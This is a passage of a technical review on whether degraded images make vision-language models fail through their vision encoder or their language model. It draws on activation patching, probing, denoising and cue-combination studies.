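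This is reasonable evidence that hard-to-recover patches and wrong answers tend to occur together, but the connector may not be the cause. Photographs taken by blind people are often out of focus. If blur makes a patch both harder to reconstruct and harder to read, the two would be linked even with a perfect connector. Checking this would require sharp and blurred versions of the same photograph, but Li and colleagues did not degrade any images.

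### Larger language models

Comparing models within a family is a rough way to exchange the language model, because developers release the same design in several sizes and most of the size difference is in the language model. Saxena and colleagues tested eight such models from three families on 133 alterations, using 869 questions sampled from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from university subjects.

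They measured the damage relative to how much each model gains from seeing the image:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered images) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without an image)

A value of 100% means the alteration removed the entire benefit of having an image. A model's mean loss in points is its mean error multiplied by its gain from the image.

| Model | MMBench, clean | MMBench, mean loss | MMMU-Pro, clean | MMMU-Pro, mean loss |
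|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 31.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 2.5 | 35.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 40.7 | 2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 37.3 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 3.3 | 41.0 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 42.0 | 0.8 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 2.4 | 31.8 | 0.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 31.2 | 0.1 |

On MMBench, the loss shrinks with size for InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, but the middle Qwen3-VL model does worse than both the smaller and larger ones. The differences are small. The mean loss falls by 0.8 points from the smallest InternVL3.5 model to the largest, or about seven of the 869 questions.

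On MMMU-Pro, larger Qwen3-VL models lose more accuracy when images are altered. Without images, all three models score about 24%, so a larger language model is no better at guessing these answers. Images add 7.1 points for the smallest model, 11.4 for the middle one and 17.0 for the largest. The smallest model therefore has little gain to lose, and on average it scored slightly higher with altered images than with clean ones. But the largest model also loses a bigger share of its gain than the middle one, 12.1% compared with 4.7%. InternVL3.5 doesn't follow this pattern, so the pattern may be specific to Qwen3-VL or result from a small sample.

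Another of the measures, mean corruption error, gives larger models a clearer advantage. It divides a model's error rate on altered images by that of a reference model, here Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best (lowest) result on MMBench, at 62.9%. But the ratio is almost the same on clean images, where Qwen's error rate of 9.3% is 63.3% of Gemma's 14.7%. Nearly all of Qwen's apparent robustness therefore reflects its higher accuracy on clean images.

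Comparing model sizes is also an imperfect substitute for swapping the language model. Qwen3-VL-30B uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not simply a larger version of the other two. When developers train the encoder along with the rest of the model, each size ends up with different encoder weights, even if they all started with the same ones, and this can change how the encoder handles damaged images. In the 2026 study, Malik and colleagues trained models on attacked images and got an average caption score of 43.5 under the strongest attack when they kept the encoder frozen, but 35.1 when they trained it too.

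Robustness differs more between model families than between model sizes. Among the models with about 4 billion parameters, the mean loss on MMBench ranges from 1.9 to 3.5 points. Strong pixelation lowered the scores of the InternVL3.5 models by 13.0 points on average and those of the Qwen3-VL models by 6.1. Saxena and colleagues suggest that architecture plays a decisive part in such differences. They may be right, but the families also differ in training data and in how they resize images, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes. The comparison does show that language-model size alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

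### A crossed experiment, but with attacks

None of these studies combines several encoders with several language models and tests every combination on ordinary degraded images. The nearest equivalent is an experiment with attacked images in the 2026 study by Malik and colleagues. They used two frozen encoders and trained the connector and language model for each on either clean or attacked images. The table shows average accuracy on four question-answering datasets under the strongest attack.

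| Encoder | Trained on clean images | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | about 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 25.9 | 30.2 |

Changing the encoder first adds 25.9 points, and then changing the training adds 4.3. If the training is changed first, it adds almost nothing, and the encoder then adds about 30. Averaged over both orders, the encoder accounts for about 28 of the 30 points and the training for about 2.

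Here, training the language model on attacked images helps only if the encoder is already robust, whereas in the invented example at the start of this section, each improvement helped less once the other was in place. With CLIP, this training also lowered average accuracy on clean images from 54.5% to 36.5%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points with AdvXLCLIP-L. This would be expected if attacked images leave almost no usable evidence in CLIP's features, because the language model would then be learning from answers that it can't connect with anything in its input.

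AdvXLCLIP-L's advantage doesn't depend on Vicuna. The researchers repeated part of the comparison in OpenFlamingo-7B, which normally uses the same CLIP encoder. Its language model is MPT-7B, which receives visual features through additional attention layers. Averaged over clean and attacked images, AdvXLCLIP-L again did better than CLIP and FARE on every task.

But these attacks tend to make the encoder look responsible, because their harm seems to depend mainly on which encoder they target. In *Robust-LLaVA*, images altered to attack the model with CLIP cut its caption score to 3.0, while the models with FARE and ViT-G described the same images about as well as clean ones. Blur and snow do not target any encoder's weaknesses, so the encoder could account for much less of a model's robustness to them.

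## Restoring clean features inside the model

If researchers exchange part of a model, the remaining parts may receive features they were not trained to use. Activation patching avoids this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and replacing some of the vectors it computes for a degraded image with those it computes for the clean version. Bhutani and colleagues used this method on seven models to find out how far into each one it could still undo the effects of the degradation.

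### From the clean run to the degraded run

At a chosen stage of the degraded run, the researchers overwrote some or all of the image tokens with those stored from the clean run, and the remaining layers then ran as usual. If S is the set of overwritten positions, the vector at position i becomes

h′ᵢ = hᵢ(clean) if i is in S, and hᵢ(degraded) otherwise

Bhutani and colleagues counted only repairable errors, meaning those a model made on the degraded image after answering correctly on the clean one.

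Their main test used 591 four-option questions from MMBench about 149 images. They repeated questions with the options in different orders and counted an image as correct only if the model was right in more than half of the versions, which makes lucky guesses less likely to count. They applied blur, noise and low light at severities chosen to lower each model's accuracy by about 15 points. The method needs a clean version of every image, so they couldn't use it on a set of real photographs taken in the dark.

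### The repair limit

Inside the language model, Bhutani and colleagues replaced all the image tokens at once, after one layer at a time. Let R(ℓ) be the share of repairable errors that this corrects at layer ℓ, and let R(in) be the share it corrects at the input to the connector. The repair limit is the first layer at which

R(ℓ) / R(in) < 0.5

They tested selected layers and interpolated between them to estimate the crossing point, where replacement corrects half as many errors as it does at the connector's input. For example, if replacement corrects 98 of 100 errors at the connector's input, 60 at layer 8 and 30 at layer 12, a straight line from 60 to 30 reaches the halfway value of 49 at about layer 9.5.

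At the first layer they tested, replacing all the image tokens corrected 92% to 100% of the repairable errors. At the last, about three-quarters of the way through the language model, it corrected 0% to 2%. A closer sweep around the crossing points gave these limits on MMBench:

| Model | Image tokens | Language-model layers | Repair limit | Limit as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 32 | 10.0 | 31% |
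| Idefics3-8B | 169 | 32 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70 (median) | 32 | 13.0 | 40% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 132 (median) | 28 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 81 | 40 | 15.6 | 39% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 256 | 36 | 17.4 | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 280 | 48 | 26.4 | 55% |

Late replacement fails because the later layers no longer depend on the image tokens. By then, attention has moved the degraded image information to the question tokens, and the model computes its answer from there. Bhutani and colleagues checked this on clean images by blocking all text-to-image attention from a given layer onwards. In LLaVA-1.5, half of the answers that depended on the image were preserved when the block began at layer 10.1, almost exactly at the repair limit. The match was looser in Qwen2-VL (12.9 against 14.1) and Gemma 4 (22.3 against 26.4).

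Replacing the text tokens instead of the image tokens gave the opposite pattern, correcting 1% to 3% of the errors at the first tested layer and 99% to 100% at the last. Bhutani and colleagues point out that inserting degraded image tokens into the clean run would be the same experiment, not a further check, because the later layers would again receive degraded image tokens and clean text tokens. They use the text results to find the layers at which either set of clean tokens is enough for the right answer. This overlap is 1.3 layers wide in LLaVA-1.5 and 4.4 in Gemma 4.

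The repair limit hardly depended on the type of damage. Within any one model, the limits for blur, noise and low light differed by at most 1.4 layers on MMBench. Bhutani and colleagues also predicted the limit from clean images alone. They swapped in image tokens from a plain gray picture and found the layer after which the swap no longer changed most answers. For a model left out of the fitting, the prediction was off by 1.5 layers on average, compared with 3.7 when assuming that the limit falls at the same relative depth in every model. The limit therefore seems to mark the point where a language model has finished taking information from the image, so it doesn't show where the damage occurred.

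That point may come much later for open-ended questions. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) exchanged vectors between runs on two clean images with different answers. When they asked Qwen3-VL-4B an open question about which object it saw, replacing the image tokens in late layers still changed the answer, and replacing the text tokens had no effect at any layer. When they gave the model a list of options for the same task, the text tokens carried much of the information. Bhutani and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so their limits may be too early for requests such as describing a blurred photograph.

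Patching can also make a model use a route it normally doesn't. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise and inserted the text-token vectors from a run on the real image. The model chose the right answer in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. This worked even for open object recognition, where the model normally reads the image tokens directly. A successful patch therefore shows that the inserted vectors are sufficient for the answer, but not that the model usually relies on them.

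### Why full restoration does not acquit the language model

The repair rate of 92% to 100% is not strong evidence against the encoder, because it follows almost entirely from the design of the experiment. The image can affect the answer only through the image tokens. If researchers replace all of them with clean ones before the first layer, the language model receives exactly the same input as in the clean run and has to give the same answer. That answer is correct because the experiment includes only questions that the model got right on the clean image.

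Recovery probably fell slightly short of 100% because the first replacement in the language model came after a layer had already run, by which point the text tokens had taken in information from the degraded image once. Bhutani and colleagues used full restoration at the earliest possible stage to check that their software worked. In a similar check, Piórczyński and colleagues replaced the output of a whole encoder layer, and the model's preference for the correct option returned exactly to its clean value every time.

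Full restoration shows that the damage enters through the image tokens and that the language model can answer the question from clean ones. It can't show whether the degraded tokens contained enough evidence for the right answer. The result would be the same if the blurred pixels no longer showed a second cyclist, if the encoder had lost the evidence, or if the degraded tokens still held it in a form that this language model never learned to use.

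Partial restoration gives a little more detail. Piórczyński and colleagues moved every image token gradually from its degraded value to its clean one:

y = (1 − α) × degraded + α × clean

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on images with strong Gaussian noise, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to α at all four stages tested, three in the encoder and one at the connector's output. Moving the features halfway to their clean values recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The language model therefore uses small improvements in its input, which counts against the idea that it ignores the image. The steady rise is an average, though, and the model's answers to individual questions may each become correct at a different value of α.

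Piórczyński and colleagues also restored the clean output of individual attention and feed-forward blocks in the encoder, one at a time. No single block recovered more than about half of the lost preference for the correct option, except the last feed-forward block in Ovis2-4B. That block makes up most of its layer's output, so replacing it is close to replacing the whole layer. The location of the most effective blocks varied by model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, much of the recovery from blur came from the first feed-forward block, whereas in InternVL3-2B small gains came from many blocks in the middle layers. Even if the encoder is at fault, developers may not be able to fix it by repairing a single component.

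### Evidence that probes can read after the limit

Bhutani and colleagues trained linear probes in five of the models to predict the correct answer from either the averaged image tokens or the last position of the prompt. At the deepest layer tested, replacing every image token corrected at most 1.2% of the errors, but the probes kept 78% to 89% of their clean-image accuracy on degraded images. The logit lens similarly kept 67% to 98% after the repair limit.

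This result doesn't show that the language model had the evidence and didn't use it. The model has already read the image tokens by that depth, so evidence that remains in them can no longer affect the answer, whether or not the model used it earlier. The percentages also cover all the questions, not only the errors, so the probes may have succeeded mostly on questions that the model also got right. A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 65% keeps 81% of its original accuracy, about the same share as the probes kept.

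In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang tried to test the link between readable evidence and answers, using clean images. With the logit lens, the correct answer was the top prediction in some middle layer for 68% to 91% of errors on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. Zhang then replaced single vectors in those layers with vectors from another image, for which the model had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL, and at most one of 50 in InternVL3 at any one layer and position.

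Zhang concludes that the readable answer has no causal effect on the output, but the choice of replacement vectors makes this result hard to interpret. To avoid copying over the right answer, Zhang took these vectors only from images with the opposite correct answer. If the model wrongly says "no" to a yes-or-no question, the replacement comes from a run that correctly ended in "no". Such a vector should push the model further towards "no", even if vectors in that layer fully control the answer. The failure to produce a "yes" is therefore weak evidence that the readable signal has no effect on the output. Bhutani and colleagues avoid this problem by using clean vectors from the same photograph, which support the right answer.

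### Denoising the pixels first

To find out whether a degraded image still contains the evidence, researchers need a repair that doesn't use the clean image. Bhutani and colleagues repaired the photographs with Gaussian noise using Restormer, a neural network that removes noise without seeing the original or knowing how strong the noise is. They gave the denoised photographs to two models and counted how many repairable errors disappeared.

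| Model | Errors corrected by denoising | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% (26 of 46) | 42–70% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70% (47 of 67) | 58–80% |

The denoiser received only the noisy pixels, so by the data processing inequality its output can't contain more information about the photograph than its input. The improvement therefore suggests that, for more than half of these errors, the noisy image still contained evidence that the model didn't use.

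The denoiser adds knowledge of its own, because it learned from many photographs what edges and textures usually look like. It can draw plausible details that weren't in the scene, as *LPLC* found with super-resolution on license plates. But that knowledge doesn't reveal whether an object in a particular photograph is on the left or the right, so the denoiser needs evidence for that from the noisy pixels. In terms of usable information, Restormer's training lets it extract evidence that the multimodal model could not extract on its own.

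Random guessing can't easily explain the result either. With four options, guessing would correct about 25% of the errors, and the lower ends of both intervals are well above that. The model also couldn't have got these answers from the question alone, because it had the same question when it failed on the noisy image.

The objection is stronger for typical scenes, where the denoiser might fill in yellow for a banana because most bananas are yellow. Testing it on unusual objects, such as a blue banana, would show how often this happens. Bhutani and colleagues didn't run such a test, so the 57% and 70% figures may overstate how often the evidence survived. They also don't report how many correct answers became wrong after denoising, and any such errors would reduce its net benefit.

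The experiment doesn't show what caused the remaining errors, since a better denoiser might have corrected some of them. It also tested only noise, which varies randomly from pixel to pixel, so averaging neighbouring pixels can remove much of it. Blur is itself an averaging of neighbouring pixels that removes fine detail.

Even where the evidence survived in the pixels, denoising doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the failure, because it changes the encoder's input and so improves everything after it. The encoder may have discarded the evidence in the noisy image, or it may have passed it on in a form the language model couldn't use.

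The result fits with what Piórczyński and colleagues found when they trained a small network to correct each token separately. The network recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy, and they conclude that a token's clean value can't be predicted from that token alone. A repair has to use the rest of the image, as Restormer does. Bhutani and colleagues used different models, questions and measures, so the gap between a quarter and 57% or 70% only roughly indicates how much the surrounding image helps.

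A multimodal model can also learn to do some of this repair itself. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes training a model to remove noise from its internal image features. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, severe noise lowered the accuracy of a LLaVA model with a CLIP encoder from 61.9% to 57.4%. With the extra training, the same noise lowered it from 63.5% to 60.4%. The training raised accuracy by 3.0 points on noisy images, but also by 1.6 points on clean ones. The method improved results for blur, weather and digital damage on all 11 benchmarks tested.

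### A dozen tokens or a third of them

Bhutani and colleagues also asked how many image tokens they had to restore. They ranked the tokens by how much restoring each one should help the model give the answer it gave for the clean image:

rᵢ = (hᵢ(clean) − hᵢ(degraded)) · ∇ᵢ log p(a)

Here a is the model's answer for the clean image, p(a) is the probability the model assigns to a when given the degraded image, and the gradient ∇ᵢ measures how quickly log p(a) changes as token i changes. The product estimates the effect of restoring token i without a separate model run for each token.

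For example, suppose each token has only two numbers, and degradation has changed one token from (3, 1) to (1, 0). Restoring it changes the vector by (2, 1). With a gradient of (0.2, −0.1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, which would multiply the probability of the right answer by about 1.35. Restoring a second token might change it by (10, 0), but if its gradient is (0, 0.2), the estimated effect is zero, so restoring it wouldn't help with this question even though it is more heavily damaged.

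They restored the highest-ranked tokens first and counted how many it took to correct half as many errors as restoring every token did. They then repeated this with ten random orders. The table gives the results for tokens restored inside the encoder.

| Model | Patches in the encoder | Ranked tokens needed | Random tokens needed | Random tokens as share of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 14.6 | 126.5 | 22% |
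| Qwen2-VL | about 528 | 12.2 | 150.6 | 29% |
| InternVL3.5 | 1,024 | 13.4 | 199.9 | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | about 280 | 22.6 | 89.4 | 32% |

The patch counts for the two Qwen models are estimates, at four patches for each of the median number of image tokens.

Piórczyński and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Under severe Gaussian noise, they had to replace about a third of the patches in the last encoder layer, chosen at random, to recover half of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the damage is not confined to a small part of the representation. Their images were larger, with 4,096 patches each in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so a third is about 1,365 patches.

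Most of the difference between 12 and 1,365 comes from the number of patches and how they were chosen. With random orders, Bhutani and colleagues needed to restore 20% to 32% of the patches, not far below a third. The severity of the damage probably explains little, since Gaussian noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 14.8 points, and full restoration in Bhutani and colleagues' token experiment corrected the answers for 14% to 20% of all degraded images.

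The two groups also measure recovery differently. Bhutani and colleagues count only repairable errors, whereas Piórczyński and colleagues measure overall accuracy, which falls if a partly restored image turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This could explain some of the remaining difference.

Piórczyński and colleagues tried choosing patches by rank, but this worked no better than choosing at random. They ranked patches by the size of each patch's clean vector or by how much that vector varied across the dataset, and neither measure depends on the question. Bhutani and colleagues' ranking used the gradient for the right answer to a particular question, and their other rankings suggest that the gradient made the difference. LLaVA-1.5 needed 199.2 tokens when they restored those that had changed most, which was more than with random choice, but only 25.3 when they ranked tokens by the size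 of the gradient alone.

Damage can therefore be spread over the whole image while the answer to one question depends on a few tokens. A repair that works for any question must still restore much of the image.

The small numbers are also partly due to how the ranking selects tokens. It takes the tokens that most help the model reach the right answer when restored and leaves out those that would push it away, so a dozen tokens can change an answer even if the evidence is spread more widely. The ranking also requires the clean photograph, so nobody could use it to repair a real degraded image.

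The chosen tokens also need not cover the object in question. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured the correlation between how much each part of the encoder's output mattered to the answer and where that part was in the image. The correlation was close to zero for most models and changed with the type of damage. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.09 under corruption from a diffusion model and 0.03 under blur. Bhutani and colleagues present their pictures of high-ranked tokens only as examples and don't claim that the ranking finds objects.

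### A model without an encoder

Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder, but it still fails on degraded images. At the severities Bhutani and colleagues chose, blur, noise and low light each lowered its MMBench accuracy by at least 15 points, allowing for sampling error. Low light lowered its accuracy by more than 30 points on CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations and depth.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how this model processes an image. Software cuts the image into squares of 48 × 48 pixels, each with 6,912 colour values. A single matrix with 35 million parameters turns each square into one image token, in place of the 550-million-parameter encoder used in the larger Gemma 4 models. The model then adds a code for the square's position and rescales the vector. A matrix of that size has only about 5,000 outputs, so it can't preserve every possible pattern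 of 6,912 values. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the matrix could probably keep most of the important information.

The design works well on clean images. On InfographicVQA, which asks about charts and posters, Google DeepMind reports 88.4 for the 12B model and 89.3 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has an encoder. Ge and colleagues found a clearer difference in how much the models use image layout. On documents, with about 260 image tokens for each model, the 26B-A4B model gained 0.20 nats more per text token from the layout than the 12B model did.

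Without an encoder, the language model has to do the encoder's work itself. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched series of models with and without encoders. In the models without one, the image tokens changed in much earlier layers of the language model, while text tokens changed almost identically in both series. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first layers act as an implicit encoder. This ability appeared suddenly during training. As the error on image-text data dropped sharply, the share of attention going to image tokens at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.22 to 0.65. They suggest that the model at first ignores image tokens because they contain nothing useful, and that ignoring them slows down learning to make them useful.

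The patching results for Gemma 4 are consistent with an implicit encoder, though one model is too few to establish the pattern. Bhutani and colleagues had to restore 74 ranked tokens directly after the matrix to get half of the full recovery, but only 22 at the first point inside the language model where repair worked well. At the start, each token contains only its own square of pixels, so the evidence about a large object is spread over many tokens. The first layers may gather it into fewer, as an encoder would. Gemma 4's late repair limit on MMBench also fits this account, but it is weaker evidence because the limit on GQA was about four layers earlier, and Qwen2-VL, which has an encoder, has a limit almost as deep relative to its size.

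If the first layers of Gemma 4 act as an encoder, they can lose information from a noisy photograph just as a separate encoder can. Gemma 4's failures show that a model can be fragile without a separate vision encoder, but they don't rule out the encoder as a cause of failure in other models. The cause is also harder to locate in Gemma 4, because the same network forms the visual features and uses them. The distinction between representation failures and utilisation failures still applies, but the boundary between them lies somewhere among the layers of the language model.

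An encoder's training may matter more than whether it is a separate part of the model. Ge and colleagues put an encoder with SigLIP 2's architecture but random weights in front of a small language model and trained both together. After 8 billion tokens, the model gained 0.007 nats from the layout of documents, less than the 0.018 nats it gained without an encoder. With SigLIP 2's trained weights, it gained 0.47 nats. This experiment used clean images, and Bhutani and colleagues chose a separate severity of degradation for each model. Neither study therefore shows whether models with encoders lose more or less accuracy than Gemma 4 12B on the same degraded photographs.

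## Whether the language model can make up for damaged features

Restoring clean image tokens corrects most answers, but someone who has only a blurred photograph has no clean tokens to restore. The language model then has to answer from the damaged tokens and any other information available to it.

Compensation means using context to recover a correct answer from the visual evidence that survives. Suppose blur has made one letter of a shop sign unreadable. The language model might infer the word from the loaves in the window, which are context from the rest of the image, or from English spelling patterns learned in training, which are prior knowledge. Both can help the model use the information left in the image tokens, but by the data processing inequality, neither can restore information the tokens have lost.

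A model that makes up for damaged features should answer questions about degraded images more accurately than the damaged object's own features would allow, and more accurately than it could by guessing without the image. If it does no better than such guesses, its answers only hide the loss of visual information.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the language model made up for damaged features. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, the strongest blur lowered the average accuracy of LLaVA-7B by 12.4 points, compared with 22.8 for Qwen-3B and 28.4 for Qwen-7B. But LLaVA-7B also kept more of its original answers, so its smaller loss may only mean that it relied less on the image.

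### Help from the rest of the image

An ear or a paw can be hard to recognise from a small piece of an image, so a model needs information from the surrounding patches to name it. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the encoder can't supply that information. The test used 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal, with 2,840 marked regions showing parts such as a tail or a muzzle. The four models tested had the same CLIP encoder but different language models, ranging from 1.1 to 13 billion parameters.

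The researchers applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering each part and found where the correct word ranked in the model's vocabulary:

score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

A word ranked first scores 1. In a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, a word ranked eighth scores 0.8. Each part's score was the highest of any of its tokens.

They then blocked attention between the part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, so the encoder's features normally contain most of the context. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made the scores collapse. But when they blocked it only in the encoder, the scores largely recovered inside the language model. The tokens had reached the language model without context, so it must have added the context through its attention.

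The more encoder layers they blocked, the later in the language model this recovery happened. Recovery also depended on the size of the language model. LLaVA-1.5-13B fully made up for a block on the last six of the 24 encoder layers, while the two 7-billion-parameter models did not, and the effects were weaker in the smallest model, TinyLLaVA. Size may matter less for ordinary damage, since language-model size alone predicted robustness poorly in Saxena and colleagues' comparison.

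Even LLaVA-1.5-13B couldn't make up for everything. Its scores fell as the block grew from the last six layers to the last 18, at which point they were almost as low as with all 24 blocked. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers extract visual features that the language model can't rebuild. But leaving those six layers open made almost no difference, so the context that the language model couldn't replace probably comes from layers 7 to 18.

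The scores may also reflect recognition of the animal more than of the part. They depend only on the rank of the correct word, so a token could score well if all of the animal's parts ranked highly. If the dataset's nine cat parts filled the top nine places in random order for a token in a cat's tail, the correct word would score about 0.86 on average, not far below the 0.89 that LLaVA-1.5-13B scored on cats without any blocking. The language model may therefore have used the surroundings only to identify the region as part of a cat, and relied on prior knowledge of what parts cats have.

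The main objection to treating this as compensation for degradation is that the photographs were undamaged, so the part and its surroundings were both sharp. The experiment only stopped the encoder from combining them, and the language model could do that instead. Blur harms every patch, so the neighbouring patches that should help have lost detail too. Piórczyński and colleagues recovered little accuracy by correcting damaged tokens one at a time. Attention across tokens might do better, but the blocking experiment can't show how much better when every token is damaged.

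### When the surroundings are noisy too

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) compared how well several multimodal models named an object when they added noise to the object, its surroundings or the whole image. The images were photographs of everyday scenes in which an image generator had replaced an object, such as a laptop in an office, with another laptop or with something that fit the scene to a greater or lesser degree.

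Without noise, the models correctly named about 80% of the original objects and about 40% to 50% of the replacements from other categories. Moderate noise lowered accuracy on the original objects to about 50%, whether it covered only the object or the whole image. Accuracy on replacements from other categories fell almost to zero, even when the replacements suited the scene. Replacing a laptop with another laptop gave about the same results as leaving the original in place, so the editing doesn't explain the difference.

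The models therefore still got some help from the surroundings when the noise covered those too. An office can still look like an office under moderate noise, but this mainly helps a model guess the most typical object. If enough evidence about the objects themselves had survived, the models should have named more of the replacements too. However, the replacements were already harder to name in clean images, which may explain part of the gap.

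At the strongest noise level, the models did best on the original objects when the surroundings were intact. An earlier study, *Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation* (2024), found that models trained for this task could identify the type of an object from its surroundings even when noise hid the object completely. Such an answer is based on visual evidence about the scene but not about the object itself.

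An object's surroundings can also mislead the models. Merlo and colleagues also scored how well each name the models gave matched the object's appearance and its correct label. Under moderate noise, the models did better on out-of-place objects when noise covered the whole image than when it covered only the object, presumably because the intact surroundings suggested a different object. When the object was clean, adding noise to the surroundings made the most out-of-place objects easier to name.

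### A blue banana and a blurred photograph

Prior knowledge can produce a wrong answer even when the model reasons correctly. Suppose a model expects 90% of bananas to be yellow and 10% to be blue, and it sees a photograph of a blue one. Bayes' rule combines the expectation with the visual evidence:

odds of blue after seeing the image = odds of blue before × strength of the evidence for blue

The strength of the evidence is the probability of getting these features from a blue banana divided by the probability of getting them from a yellow one.

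| Photograph | Strength of evidence for blue | Odds of blue | Probability of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1/9 | 10% |
| Blurred | 3 to 1 | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| Sharp | 99 to 1 | 1/9 × 99 = 11 | 92% |

The model should answer "blue" for the sharp photograph and "yellow" for the blurred one, even though the blurred features favour blue. "Yellow" is wrong, but the error comes from sound reasoning on weak evidence. With this prior, the evidence must favour blue by more than 9 to 1 to justify answering "blue", whereas with an even prior 3 to 1 would be more than enough. Veikherman and colleagues separate representation failures from utilisation failures by whether the features contain enough signal for the correct answer. Whether they do therefore depends partly on the prior.

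Combining the evidence with the prior can still be the best policy over many photographs. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs of bananas, half sharp and half blurred, and 90% of the bananas in each half are yellow. The features favour the correct colour 99% of the time in the sharp photographs and 75% of the time in the blurred ones.

| Policy | Correct on 500 sharp | Correct on 500 blurred | Total |
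|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the features alone | 495 | 375 | 870 |
| Always answer "yellow" | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Combine features and prior | 495 | 450 | 945 |

The combined policy does better than either alternative over the whole set. But on the blurred half it always answers "yellow", as a model without the image would, so those answers alone aren't enough to tell sound reasoning from masking. The model's confidence would show the difference. If the reasoning is sound, the probability of blue should be 25% when the blurred features favour blue and about 4% when they favour yellow.

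This defence of the model works only if its prior suits the photographs it is given. On a test set made entirely of blue bananas, a model that follows a prior of 90% yellow will often fail. The calculation also doesn't show which stage weakened the evidence to 3 to 1.

### Weighing an image against a passage of text

Researchers can test whether models give weaker evidence less influence by pairing an image with a text that contradicts it, then degrading one or the other. Psychologists have long used this method to study how people combine sight with touch or hearing. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) gives the standard rule for estimating a quantity from two independent sources:

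weight on the text = (1 / σ²_text) / (1 / σ²_text + 1 / σ²_image)

Here σ is the typical size of a source's error. Suppose a passage gives a length of 10 cm with a typical error of 1 cm, and the image suggests 14 cm with a typical error of 2 cm. The text gets a weight of 0.8, and the best estimate is 10.8 cm. If blur doubles the image's error to 4 cm, the text's weight rises to 0.94 and the estimate moves to 10.2 cm.

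Multimodal models adjust in the right direction but not far enough. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that the weight six models gave to an image changed with its reliability at only 11% to 82% of the ideal rate. A very coarse image, however, could lose its influence completely when the ideal weight was small but not zero. The percentages depend on assumptions about errors in the text, and four of the six models used language models from the Qwen family.

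### A formula for the model's choice

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) applied the same idea to questions for which an image and a text passage support different answers. They assembled 2,765 examples from sets of scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes. In one example, the image shows a clear blue sky and the passage describes an overcast grey one. They blurred each image at five strengths and replaced 20% to 100% of the words in the passage with random ones. Including the clean versions, this gave 36 combinations of image and passage for every example.

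For each of four models, they measured how strongly it preferred the text's answer to the image's. They expressed the preference as log-odds, so positive numbers favour the text and negative ones favour the image. The predicted preference is

s = π₀ + β_T e_T + β_V e_V

where π₀ is the preference when the model sees only the question, e_T is how far adding the passage alone moves it, and e_V is how far adding the image alone moves it. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each model and dataset.

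Suppose π₀ is 0.5, the passage adds 2 and the sharp image adds −3, with both weights equal to 1. The total is −0.5, so the image's answer is more likely. If blur weakens the image's contribution to −1 and the weights stay the same, the total becomes 1.5, and the text's answer becomes more likely, with a probability of 82%.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences on new examples where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse, which suggests that the models combine the two sources. The fitted weights predicted preferences almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the images and made the passages vaguer instead of scrambling them.

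On clean inputs, the passage supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, probably because the passage states the answer while the image has to be interpreted. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave visual evidence more weight than textual evidence. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" reported by earlier researchers comes largely from stronger textual evidence. If so, blur may push a model towards the text by reducing the evidence the image supplies, even if the model gives visual evidence as much weight as before.

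This doesn't identify the faulty component, because e_V is calculated from the model's answers, and a loss at any stage would lower e_V.

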